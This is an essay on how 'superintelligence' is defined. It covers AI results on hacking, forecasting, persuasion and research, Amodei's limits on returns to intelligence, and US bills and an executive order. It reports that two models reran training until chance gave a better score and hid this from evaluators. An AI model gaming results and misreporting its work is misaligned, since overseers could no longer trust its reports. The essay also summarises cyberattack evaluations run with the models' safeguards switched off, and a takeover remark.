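The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. One of Windows's defences against password theft was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models appear to connect from inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outward-facing computers. Unlike most companies'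 networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real employees.

Even allowing for all this, progress was very fast. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and easier network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, though AISI recorded that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, two models were succeeding in every attempt on a much harder network.

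GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so it has reached the ceiling of the test, though not of the field. It also needed only about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time, an improvement the success rates don't show. There are also harder tests, such as those from the security company Irregular, which gives models real software and hardware to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium ones, 39 per cent of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so challenges that are harder for people are evidently not always harder for the model.

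What an attacker can do also depends on the target. If a system had no flaws, even a superintelligence would have none to exploit. As defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, attackers may have fewer left to use.

### Inventing a training method

AI did much worse when the research organisation Epoch AI asked it to do original AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a method for improving an AI model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human researchers' paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

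GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time. The figure is 35 per cent if we ignore that Sol's method made training much slower. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both hid that they had done so. Their reasoning shows that they knew the practice would be misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

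Newer models probably had the human paper in their training data but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method without attribution. So the idea was hard to implement as well as to come up with.

This is one task, with one human method for comparison, and the two main models were not the newest by the time the results came out. People had already done better, so the ceiling for AI research must be well above the models' level. The result suggests that success at proofs and hacking does not automatically carry over to AI research. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and a stolen password either works or doesn't. A training experiment gives a noisy number, and someone has to judge whether the improvement is real and worth pursuing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly attributes the agents'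 shortcomings to a lack of creativity and judgement, though it leaves open how quickly better training could fix this.

The strongest models can also fail at more ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

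### Forecasting

In some fields, people may already be close to the best possible performance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They think AI can far outperform people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, such as chess, where people are limited by how slowly they think. In many other tasks, they expect most of the remaining error to be "irreducible" because the events themselves are partly random.

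For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The trained people could work in teams and use simple automated tools.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If events of some kind happen 70 per cent of the time, and nothing distinguishes one from another in advance, the lowest possible average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecaster achieves it by saying 70 per cent every time. Someone who always says 60 per cent averages 0.22, which is only slightly worse.

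But how much error is irreducible depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose a closer look divides the same events into two groups, two-thirds of them with a 95 per cent chance of happening and one-third with a 20 per cent chance. A forecaster who could tell the groups apart would have an average error of 0.085. The person who said 70 per cent every time would, in a sense, have been right to think she was at the limit, given what she knew.

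The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots did against ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
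|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest gap is so small that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce one at least as large about 94 per cent of the time. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

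In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. An extrapolation from the institute's earlier results, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, had put parity in mid-2027. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all come from 2024, so AI systems have had two years to improve while the human scores stayed fixed. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to give more weight to the Metaculus results, where humans and AI systems answer the same new questions. Some papers have claimed that AI beats superforecasters on old questions, but *AI forecasting in 2026* questions those claims because information about the answers can leak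 into the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has matched the professionals without clearly beating them. But we would see the same result if AI were passing through human level and still improving. The bots gained about 20 points between the middle of 2025 and the summer of 2026. If the prediction is right, the bots' score should now level off near zero. If it reaches 10 or 20, people were not at the limit of how well anyone can forecast.

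ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, human or AI, reliably beat that price, and most would have done better to copy it. Markets may therefore be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy on such questions, though a market combines the views of many people and, increasingly, of AIs. However, a founder told the blogger Scott Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says he believes the claim, but he was unlikely to hear from founders whose AIs had lost money.

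de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a better reason to expect more progress. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, and has changed his mind. He says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Some of the mistakes that AI forecasters still make are also mundane. They can't open certain web pages, for instance, which has nothing to do with the randomness of world events.

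### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the prediction. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a person.

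Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why a result like this would not settle the matter. People lose nothing by changing their minds in an online debate, and the two were writing about persuading people to harm their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. Its 1,242 participants took a quiz that paid for correct answers, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants went along with Claude about 68 per cent of the time and with people about 60 per cent of the time, and Claude's lead was larger when the answer was wrong.

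This is still some way from the prediction. The sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than experienced salespeople or fraudsters. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and models of that generation had room to improve. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, which found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The training also tended to make the model's claims less accurate.

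*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a more general objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who use AI. It argues that this comparison counts any improvement in AI as an improvement in the people, so AI could never pull ahead except where people only get in its way, as in chess. The essay also disputes the idea that people fall far behind only when speed matters. It gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at around 40 per cent before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. Scientists already had computers for that problem but lacked a good enough method.

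### From one field to the next

When an AI beats the best person at a task, the ceiling on performance must be at least as high as the AI's level, but it could be slightly or enormously higher. A later AI that beats the first one raises that minimum, as AlphaGo Zero did when it beat AlphaGo. Finding the ceiling itself requires solving the problem completely, as Schaeffer did with checkers, and hardly anything outside games can be solved like that.

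One field is also a poor guide to another. Checkers and Go are both two-player board games with simple rules and no luck. Before computers, an expert in either would have called its best players extraordinarily good. In checkers they were nearly perfect, but in Go they were so far from perfect that a program with three days of training could easily beat the program that had beaten one of them. If human performance alone couldn't reveal that difference, it can't reveal how much room for improvement there is in medicine or diplomacy.

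## Whether more intelligence keeps producing more results

An AI with far more medical skill than any doctor would not necessarily cure far more patients. The patients might need an untested drug, and the trial might take five years however intelligent the tester is. People could therefore be far below the ceiling on skill but already close to the ceiling on what greater skill can achieve.

Returns to intelligence are the extra progress that comes from applying more intelligence to a problem. They are high when only an idea is missing, and close to zero when progress depends on waiting for a physical process, such as bread rising.

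### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he thinks people should get used to asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. Economists similarly ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine, and the answer depends on what the business is short of. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

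Amodei listed five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little evidence from accelerators to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. People are a third limit, because their laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. The last two are chaotic systems, which nobody can predict far ahead, and the laws of physics.

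Amodei expects that with millions of fast AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10 years. He argues against two more extreme views: that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and that it would add very little because the world is short of data and slow to change.

He bases this on how biology has advanced. He thinks more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

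The repeated successes are fairly weak evidence, since one success helps bring about the next. The delay over CRISPR is stronger evidence, since much of what was missing was an idea. But even this is easy to exaggerate in hindsight, because biologists in the 1980s knew about many oddities in bacteria, and most never led to anything.

In a later interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence". He said the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, but "the real world has a lot of limiters". He doubted that a godlike machine would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology.

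### Slowing down or stopping

"Diminishing returns" can mean that results keep growing but ever more slowly, or that they approach a limit and practically stop growing. The difference matters a great deal if intelligence is about to increase enormously.

Results could keep growing quickly even if the returns to intelligence diminish steeply. Suppose results rise with the cube root of the intelligence applied, so that doubling them takes eight times as much. Forethought estimates that if current trends last until AI contributes as much research effort as people do, AI's contribution will then grow at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The cube root of 25 is about 2.9, so once AI was doing nearly all the research, results would still almost triple every year.

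Suppose instead that research needs intelligence and laboratory equipment equally, and its results are the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Without more equipment, no amount of added intelligence can quite double the results.

| Intelligence applied | Results under the cube-root rule | Results with fixed equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.82 |
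| 100 | 4.64 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Just under 2 |

The two rules are almost impossible to tell apart up to four times the starting level, but at a thousand times that level, one gives five times as much as the other. Someone who had studied only people, or AI a little better than people, could easily fit the wrong rule to the evidence and be badly wrong about what comes later.

The equipment can also increase. Amodei expects AI to get around many of the other limits in time, for example by replacing experiments on animals with experiments on cells, or by making clinical trials less necessary. If equipment in the second rule rises to 10 while intelligence rises to 100, the results rise to about 18 instead of 1.98. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI could increase whatever is scarce. Some of Amodei's critics think it would design robots that run experiments at least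 ten times as fast as human technicians. Such robots would speed up tasks like pipetting but would not shorten the time cells take to grow.

Cheaper intelligence can also produce more results, even if better intelligence doesn't. A village without a doctor would gain much more from an ordinary doctor than a teaching hospital would from a brilliant one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if hardware and software keep improving at recent rates. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost less than $1,000 in ten years. They expect this to turn much mental work into a commodity even if the best AI systems stop improving. They think any tasks that still require people would become the new bottlenecks.

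### Thinking time and experiment time

Slow experiments can limit how much a faster-thinking AI speeds up research. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, with three spent on experiments and seven on thinking, which here includes reading, planning and analysing results. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in about 26 days. The experiments would still take three years, so the whole project would go only about 3.3 times as fast.

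Faster thinking would hardly help, because the project would last three years even if the thinking took no time. If the AI instead needed only half the experiments, the project would take about 19 months, which is 6.4 times as fast as originally. Computer designers call this pattern Amdahl's law. The speed-up is 1/(*ek* + (1 − *e*)/*s*), where *e* is the share of the original time spent on experiments, *k* is the fraction of that experiment time still needed, and *s* is how many times faster the thinking has become.

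| Thinking speed | Experiment time still needed | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | All | 3.7 years | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | All | 3.07 years | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | All | 3 years | 3.3 times |
| 100 times | Half | 1.57 years | 6.4 times |
| 100 times | A tenth | 0.37 years | 27 times |

A ten-year research project might involve seven years of thinking and three years of experiments. For the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would also have to cut the experiments to about eleven months. If the experiments took seven of the ten years, the faster thinking alone would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. This is why Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy particle physics.

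The calculation covers one project, but a company with enough laboratories and patients could run a thousand at once. Amodei relies on this when he says he is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one, even though the average pace in the first case is at least as high. Experiments have a minimum delay, and researchers have to repeat some of them several times to learn what they need, so running more projects at once doesn't make any single project faster.

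Another assumption in the model is that the AI has the same thoughts as people, only faster. A better thinker might solve a problem that people would never have solved at any speed, or see after a month that a project was hopeless and save the nine years it would still have taken. But an AI that suggests a thousand promising drugs could also make the queue for testing longer.

One example of this imbalance is from September 2026. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and that the agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The company's experts did not know what the system did, so they could not tell whether it would be useful.

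### Fewer and better experiments

Once thinking is very fast, the only way to speed the project up much further is to spend less time on experiments. Amodei accepts that AI could help with this by designing better experiments and learning more from the first round, so that the second round can focus on the important questions.

Some of his critics go much further. They argue that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so a powerful enough mind could in principle calculate many of the things that people discover by experiment. Others reply that the laws don't describe the starting conditions. Nobody could work out from the laws alone what a dog is, let alone which proteins go wrong in a dog with arthritis. Many facts in biology depend on how evolution happened to go, so people have to learn them by observation.

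The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that AI would need as many experiments as people do. People may have learned only a small part of what they could from the data they already have. Nobody knows how large that part is, because finding out would require a mind smarter than ours.

Clinical trials are an example of how better thinking can save time later. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a huge number of patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. In a standard trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that helps five times as much needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough.

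But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. Testing whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives takes decades unless researchers can find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the result. Amodei thinks reliable signs of ageing might be the most important thing missing from longevity research.

AI might also achieve a lot with no new experiments, because people don't use much of what is already known. For example, scientists in one field miss results in another. Critics of Amodei mention how long it has taken to work out how some very common illnesses spread, and then to get doctors and the public to act on the findings. An AI that had read everything could be much better at noticing useful facts, but getting people to act on them is harder. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Engineers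 understand all three well, so more intelligence would help only if it changed people's minds or found designs they objected to less.

The critics' best point is that nobody has measured where the returns to intelligence diminish. No one has applied a thousand times as much thought to cancer as all of humanity has so far, and it would be quite a coincidence if the benefits ran out just above the level of the smartest people alive. This is a reason to doubt that 100 million geniuses could do nearly everything a far greater mind could, but without measurements we also can't be confident that the greater mind would cure every disease in a month. Amodei calls his own figures a guess.

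### Amodei's view in 2026

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, largely repeats his earlier forecast of a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. It adds that many of the effects on society may come a few years after the AI that makes them possible, because some businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Amodei expects this to delay the effects but not prevent them, since new companies that use AI well can replace the slow ones.

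In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) put more emphasis on how slowly governments act. The US Congress can take several years to act, and he thought AI could go from an amusing toy to a country's worth of geniuses in that time. Forethought illustrates this mismatch by imagining the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

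By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted companies to slow down improvements in AI so that work on its risks could keep up. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which means between 2031 and 2036. In 2024 he had written about similar achievements coming in 7 to 12 years if very capable AI arrived soon, which gives the same dates.

He still acknowledges the limits. In November, after Anthropic's shares began trading, he said that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time", although AI could speed them up substantially. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) quotes the remark and his admission that there are only early results so far.

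Some of the limits Amodei describes apply only to an AI that respects them. A well-behaved AI waits for patients to consent and for regulators to read the results. This helps reconcile his writing about medicine, where he can seem to expect modest returns from more intelligence, with his writing about danger, where he can seem to expect enormous ones. In the January essay, he says that a data centre full of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He told Douthat that an AI with no concern for people might go to Mars and cover it with automated factories, and that the limit he had in mind was on how fast society can change humanely.

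The same small increase in intelligence could also matter much more in a contest than in medicine, because a contestant only has to be better than the other side. A company that bids 1 per cent less than its rival can win the entire contract, and a slightly better general can win the entire war. A drug has to work against the disease, and one that is slightly better than last year's may save few additional lives.

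### Whether results belong in the definition

Amodei's view of the returns to intelligence led people who follow AI risk to argue online about whether he believes in superintelligence. One critic claimed that he probably doesn't. The critic took this belief to mean that people can build AI well above human level and that the extra intelligence would bring much more power to steer the world. The critic argued that someone who believed this would expect far stranger things than cures for diseases, such as machines that build almost anything from individual molecules.

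Others objected that "superintelligence" only means something much smarter than people, as in Bostrom's definitions, and that its effects are a separate question. Millions of fast geniuses working together would meet that definition, so on this reading Amodei clearly believes in superintelligence but expects it to change the world more slowly than the critic does. The critic answered that he had meant the word to name a bundle of beliefs, including that the effects would be vast and rapid, and that another name would do just as well.

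The objectors are right that the meaning of "superintelligence" should not include rapid effects. If it did, "superintelligence would take decades to transform the world" would contradict itself, and nobody could use the word to discuss whether that claim is true. Leaving the effects out also makes the disagreement much easier to describe. One participant divided it into three questions: how intelligent AI can become, how hard the world is to change, and whether a very intelligent AI would have both the means and the wish to change it radically. They guessed that Amodei and the critic differ mostly on the second question and hardly at all on the first.

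A definition can still depend on effects through the tasks it lists. Under Genewein and colleagues' one-year limit, for example, an AI could fail to prove that a drug prevents dementia, however intelligent it is, because patients would still age at the normal rate. A definition meant to measure intelligence alone should either leave out such tasks or count only the thinking that goes into them.

### Intelligence and power

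In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Better technology gives people today far more power than their ancestors had 20,000 years ago, even though their brains are much the same. A brilliant AI that could only suggest chess moves would have almost no power, while a simple program that controlled a dam's floodgates would have a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on how much power people give AI.

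Intelligence and power are different, but intelligence is one way to get power. OpenAI's models gained some power when they broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. Amodei points out that an AI without a body could take control of existing robots, speed up the design of new ones, or pay people to do things for it. Restricting what AI can reach is still worthwhile, but a restriction that stops one model may not stop a smarter one.

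Genewein and colleagues also expect much to depend on how AI connects to the physical world and what the law allows it to do there. Designing a bridge is mental work, but building it requires pouring concrete and waiting for it to set. Even an AI that controlled every machine on Earth could not find out in a week how a new drug affects people after twenty years. Nor could it discover what two people said on a walk in 1850 if neither told anyone or wrote it down.

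## How companies, campaigners and governments use the word

Most of the definitions so far come from researchers and philosophers, who needed the word for an argument. Most people now encounter it in company announcements, petitions or government documents. A company can announce that it is building superintelligence without saying exactly what would count, but a legislator who wants to ban it has to define it more carefully, because a court may have to decide whether somebody has built it.

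### What companies want to build

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He didn't explain what that sense was, but he wanted superintelligence to speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people could manage alone and so make the world much richer. OpenAI had set up a team to prepare for superintelligence eighteen months earlier, but its official goal then was still AGI.

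In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was, before anything else, a superintelligence research company. He also wrote that ChatGPT was already, in some big sense, more powerful than any human who had ever lived. OpenAI was still pursuing superintelligence, so he apparently meant more by the word than that kind of power.

On the *Big Technology Podcast* in December 2025, Altman finally suggested defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with help from AI, of being president of the United States, running a major company or leading a very large scientific laboratory. Including people who have help from AI makes the definition much harder to meet. By that standard, a chess program would not have qualified until human partners could no longer improve its play. This is close to the "human obsolescence"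 standard that Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected.

Altman's bar is at least specific about the people and the tasks, but it would be very hard to test. No country is likely to give an AI a trial term as president, and nobody can rerun the same term with someone else in charge. Part of a president's job is also to be the person the voters chose, which has little to do with intelligence. Laboratories would be easier to compare, but it might take a decade to see whose discoveries mattered, so an AI could meet the bar years before anyone could show that it had.

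In a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, described an AI for everyone that would help them reach their own goals, create things and be a better friend. He expected people to use it largely through devices such as glasses that pick up what their wearers see and hear. He contrasted this with the plans of others in the industry, who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

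Zuckerberg's letter doesn't say how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence. "Personal" describes who would use the AI and what for, and a fairly modest assistant could do most of what he listed. For example, an app that remembers birthdays already makes some people better friends. But on a call with investors the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. That is one of the strictest definitions anyone has given, since it allows no exceptions. An AI that met it could presumably automate most valuable work, whoever owned it. On this account, Meta differs from its rivals in what it would do with superintelligence, and the AI itself could be the same.

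Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a different kind of superintelligence in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from November 2025. It would be very advanced AI that always serves people, works on particular problems and has limited autonomy, and he expected it to be fairly specialised. One of his examples was "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose the full range of illnesses at expert level and help hospitals plan. Microsoft had already tested a diagnostic system on difficult cases from a medical journal. The system got about 85 per cent right and a group of doctors got about 20 per cent, although the doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks.

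By most definitions, an AI that is superb at medicine and useless at everything else is narrow AI, like a chess program. Suleyman uses "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than humans at a much smaller range of tasks. He had a good reason, because a specialised system is probably easier to control than one that can do anything. But the name is confusing, because someone who hears that Microsoft is building superintelligence will probably picture the unlimited, highly autonomous kind that Suleyman says he wants to avoid.

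### Writing a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this would be done safely and controllably. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

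A loose definition is fine for this, because people who disagree about which system would be the first superintelligence can still agree that nobody should build one yet. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) also quoted the Statement among its reasons to stop building AI data centres. Enforcing that bill would have required identifying data centres, not a superintelligence.

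In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed to ban superintelligence itself. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who tried to get round the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids, so whether the ban survives in court could depend on how it defines superintelligence.

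The bill would ban any AI system that meets either part of its definition. In the summary, the first part covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording was narrower in the bill the two lawmakers introduced on 23 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the system now has to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. The second part covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

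Suppose an official had to apply these tests to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network but did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

| Test | Does GPT-6.2 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (2025 Statement) | No |
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (summary) | Very probably, if "humans" means typical adults |
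| Beats humans in most domains or tasks (bill) | Depends on which humans, and on who writes the list of tasks |
| Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity (bill) | Nobody can test this directly |
| Took 10²⁵ or more operations to train (bill, for "advanced AI") | Almost certainly |

Neither version of the comparison specifies which humans the system has to match or beat. If they are typical adults, the ban in the summary would cover several products already on sale and would in effect be a ban on AGI. It may cover no existing system if the comparison is with the best experts in each field. An official would also have to choose the tasks, and the result would be very different for a list made up mostly of exam questions, coding and translation than for a list of jobs that take a month and involve other people.

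The part about disempowering humanity is closer to what Sanders and Casar are worried about, but officials can't test for it by letting a system try. Testers can measure some of the skills involved, such as hacking or deception, but someone then has to judge whether those skills would be enough. The answer also depends on the world's defences: a model that could overwhelm those of 2026 might fail against those of 2030, so the same program could stop being a superintelligence without anyone changing it. The summary broadens this part further by counting "undermining the U.S. government" as a way to disempower humanity. A system that wrote very effective propaganda might do that, even if it were far less intelligent than a person in every other way.

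An AI needs to meet only one of the two parts of Sanders and Casar's definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill in September 2025 with a similar phrase about matching or exceeding human performance. Their definition also required the AI to work on its own for long periods and to have the potential to improve itself beyond human control. An AI that is good at many tasks but only answers questions would fall outside their definition but could fall inside Sanders and Casar's.

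The bill has a further category, "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, and Casar said the bill would ban systems that display them. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as only a warning sign for regulators to watch. If deception alone is enough for a ban, the bill could cover existing models, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both hid from Epoch AI that they had rerun training until they got a lucky score.

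The easiest test to apply is the bill's limit on training computation. The bill would pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. If a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 per cent of the time, 10,000 chips reach the limit in about 29 days. An inspector could check that from purchase records and electricity bills, without testing the model. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, from 2023, took about twice the limit.

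But a limit like this measures the computation used to train a model, and the relation between computation and ability keeps changing. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would need about 1.2 × 10²³ in 2030, and the limit would no longer stop developers from training it. The limit would have to fall every year to keep covering models of the same ability. It makes sense as an easy way to decide which systems to examine more closely. It makes much less sense as a definition of superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar don't use it as one.

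There is a case for deliberately setting the legal threshold for superintelligence too low. If the first superintelligence could be a catastrophe and nobody knows where the danger starts, a law with a precise, high bar might forbid it only after it was too late. Several employees of AI companies support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence for similar reasons. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

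A low threshold for superintelligence would forbid things that the bill's supporters want to keep. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, some of which may need systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. The low threshold also puts off allies. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the two lawmakers but asked for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. A later version with a better chance would probably need to name the comparison group and let the new department publish and update the list of tests.

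### The American renaming

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he was adopting "super intelligence" as the name for all AI. He said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that he called the new name a "much more accurate term" and hoped the rest of the world would use it in official documents too. In the same speech he promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. He also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between two names. Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" received 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, ahead of "superior intelligence".

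Trump signed executive order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal departments and agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their existing wording unless they are amended.

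The order defines super intelligence as anything that counts as artificial intelligence under a 2020 statute. The statute covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set. It requires no particular level of ability, so a program that suggests films or flags suspicious card payments qualifies. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress, a deadline that fell on 28 November.

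On the day Trump signed the executive order, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the accord as separate from the order. The accord did not require its signatories to change the term they used, and several still said "AI" at the event.

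*Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) gives the best account of who switched from "AI" to "superintelligence". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was the keenest. He had begun to call data centres "superintelligence factories", and when he said "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." Elon Musk of xAI also corrected himself. Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had already been using "superintelligence" for more than a year.

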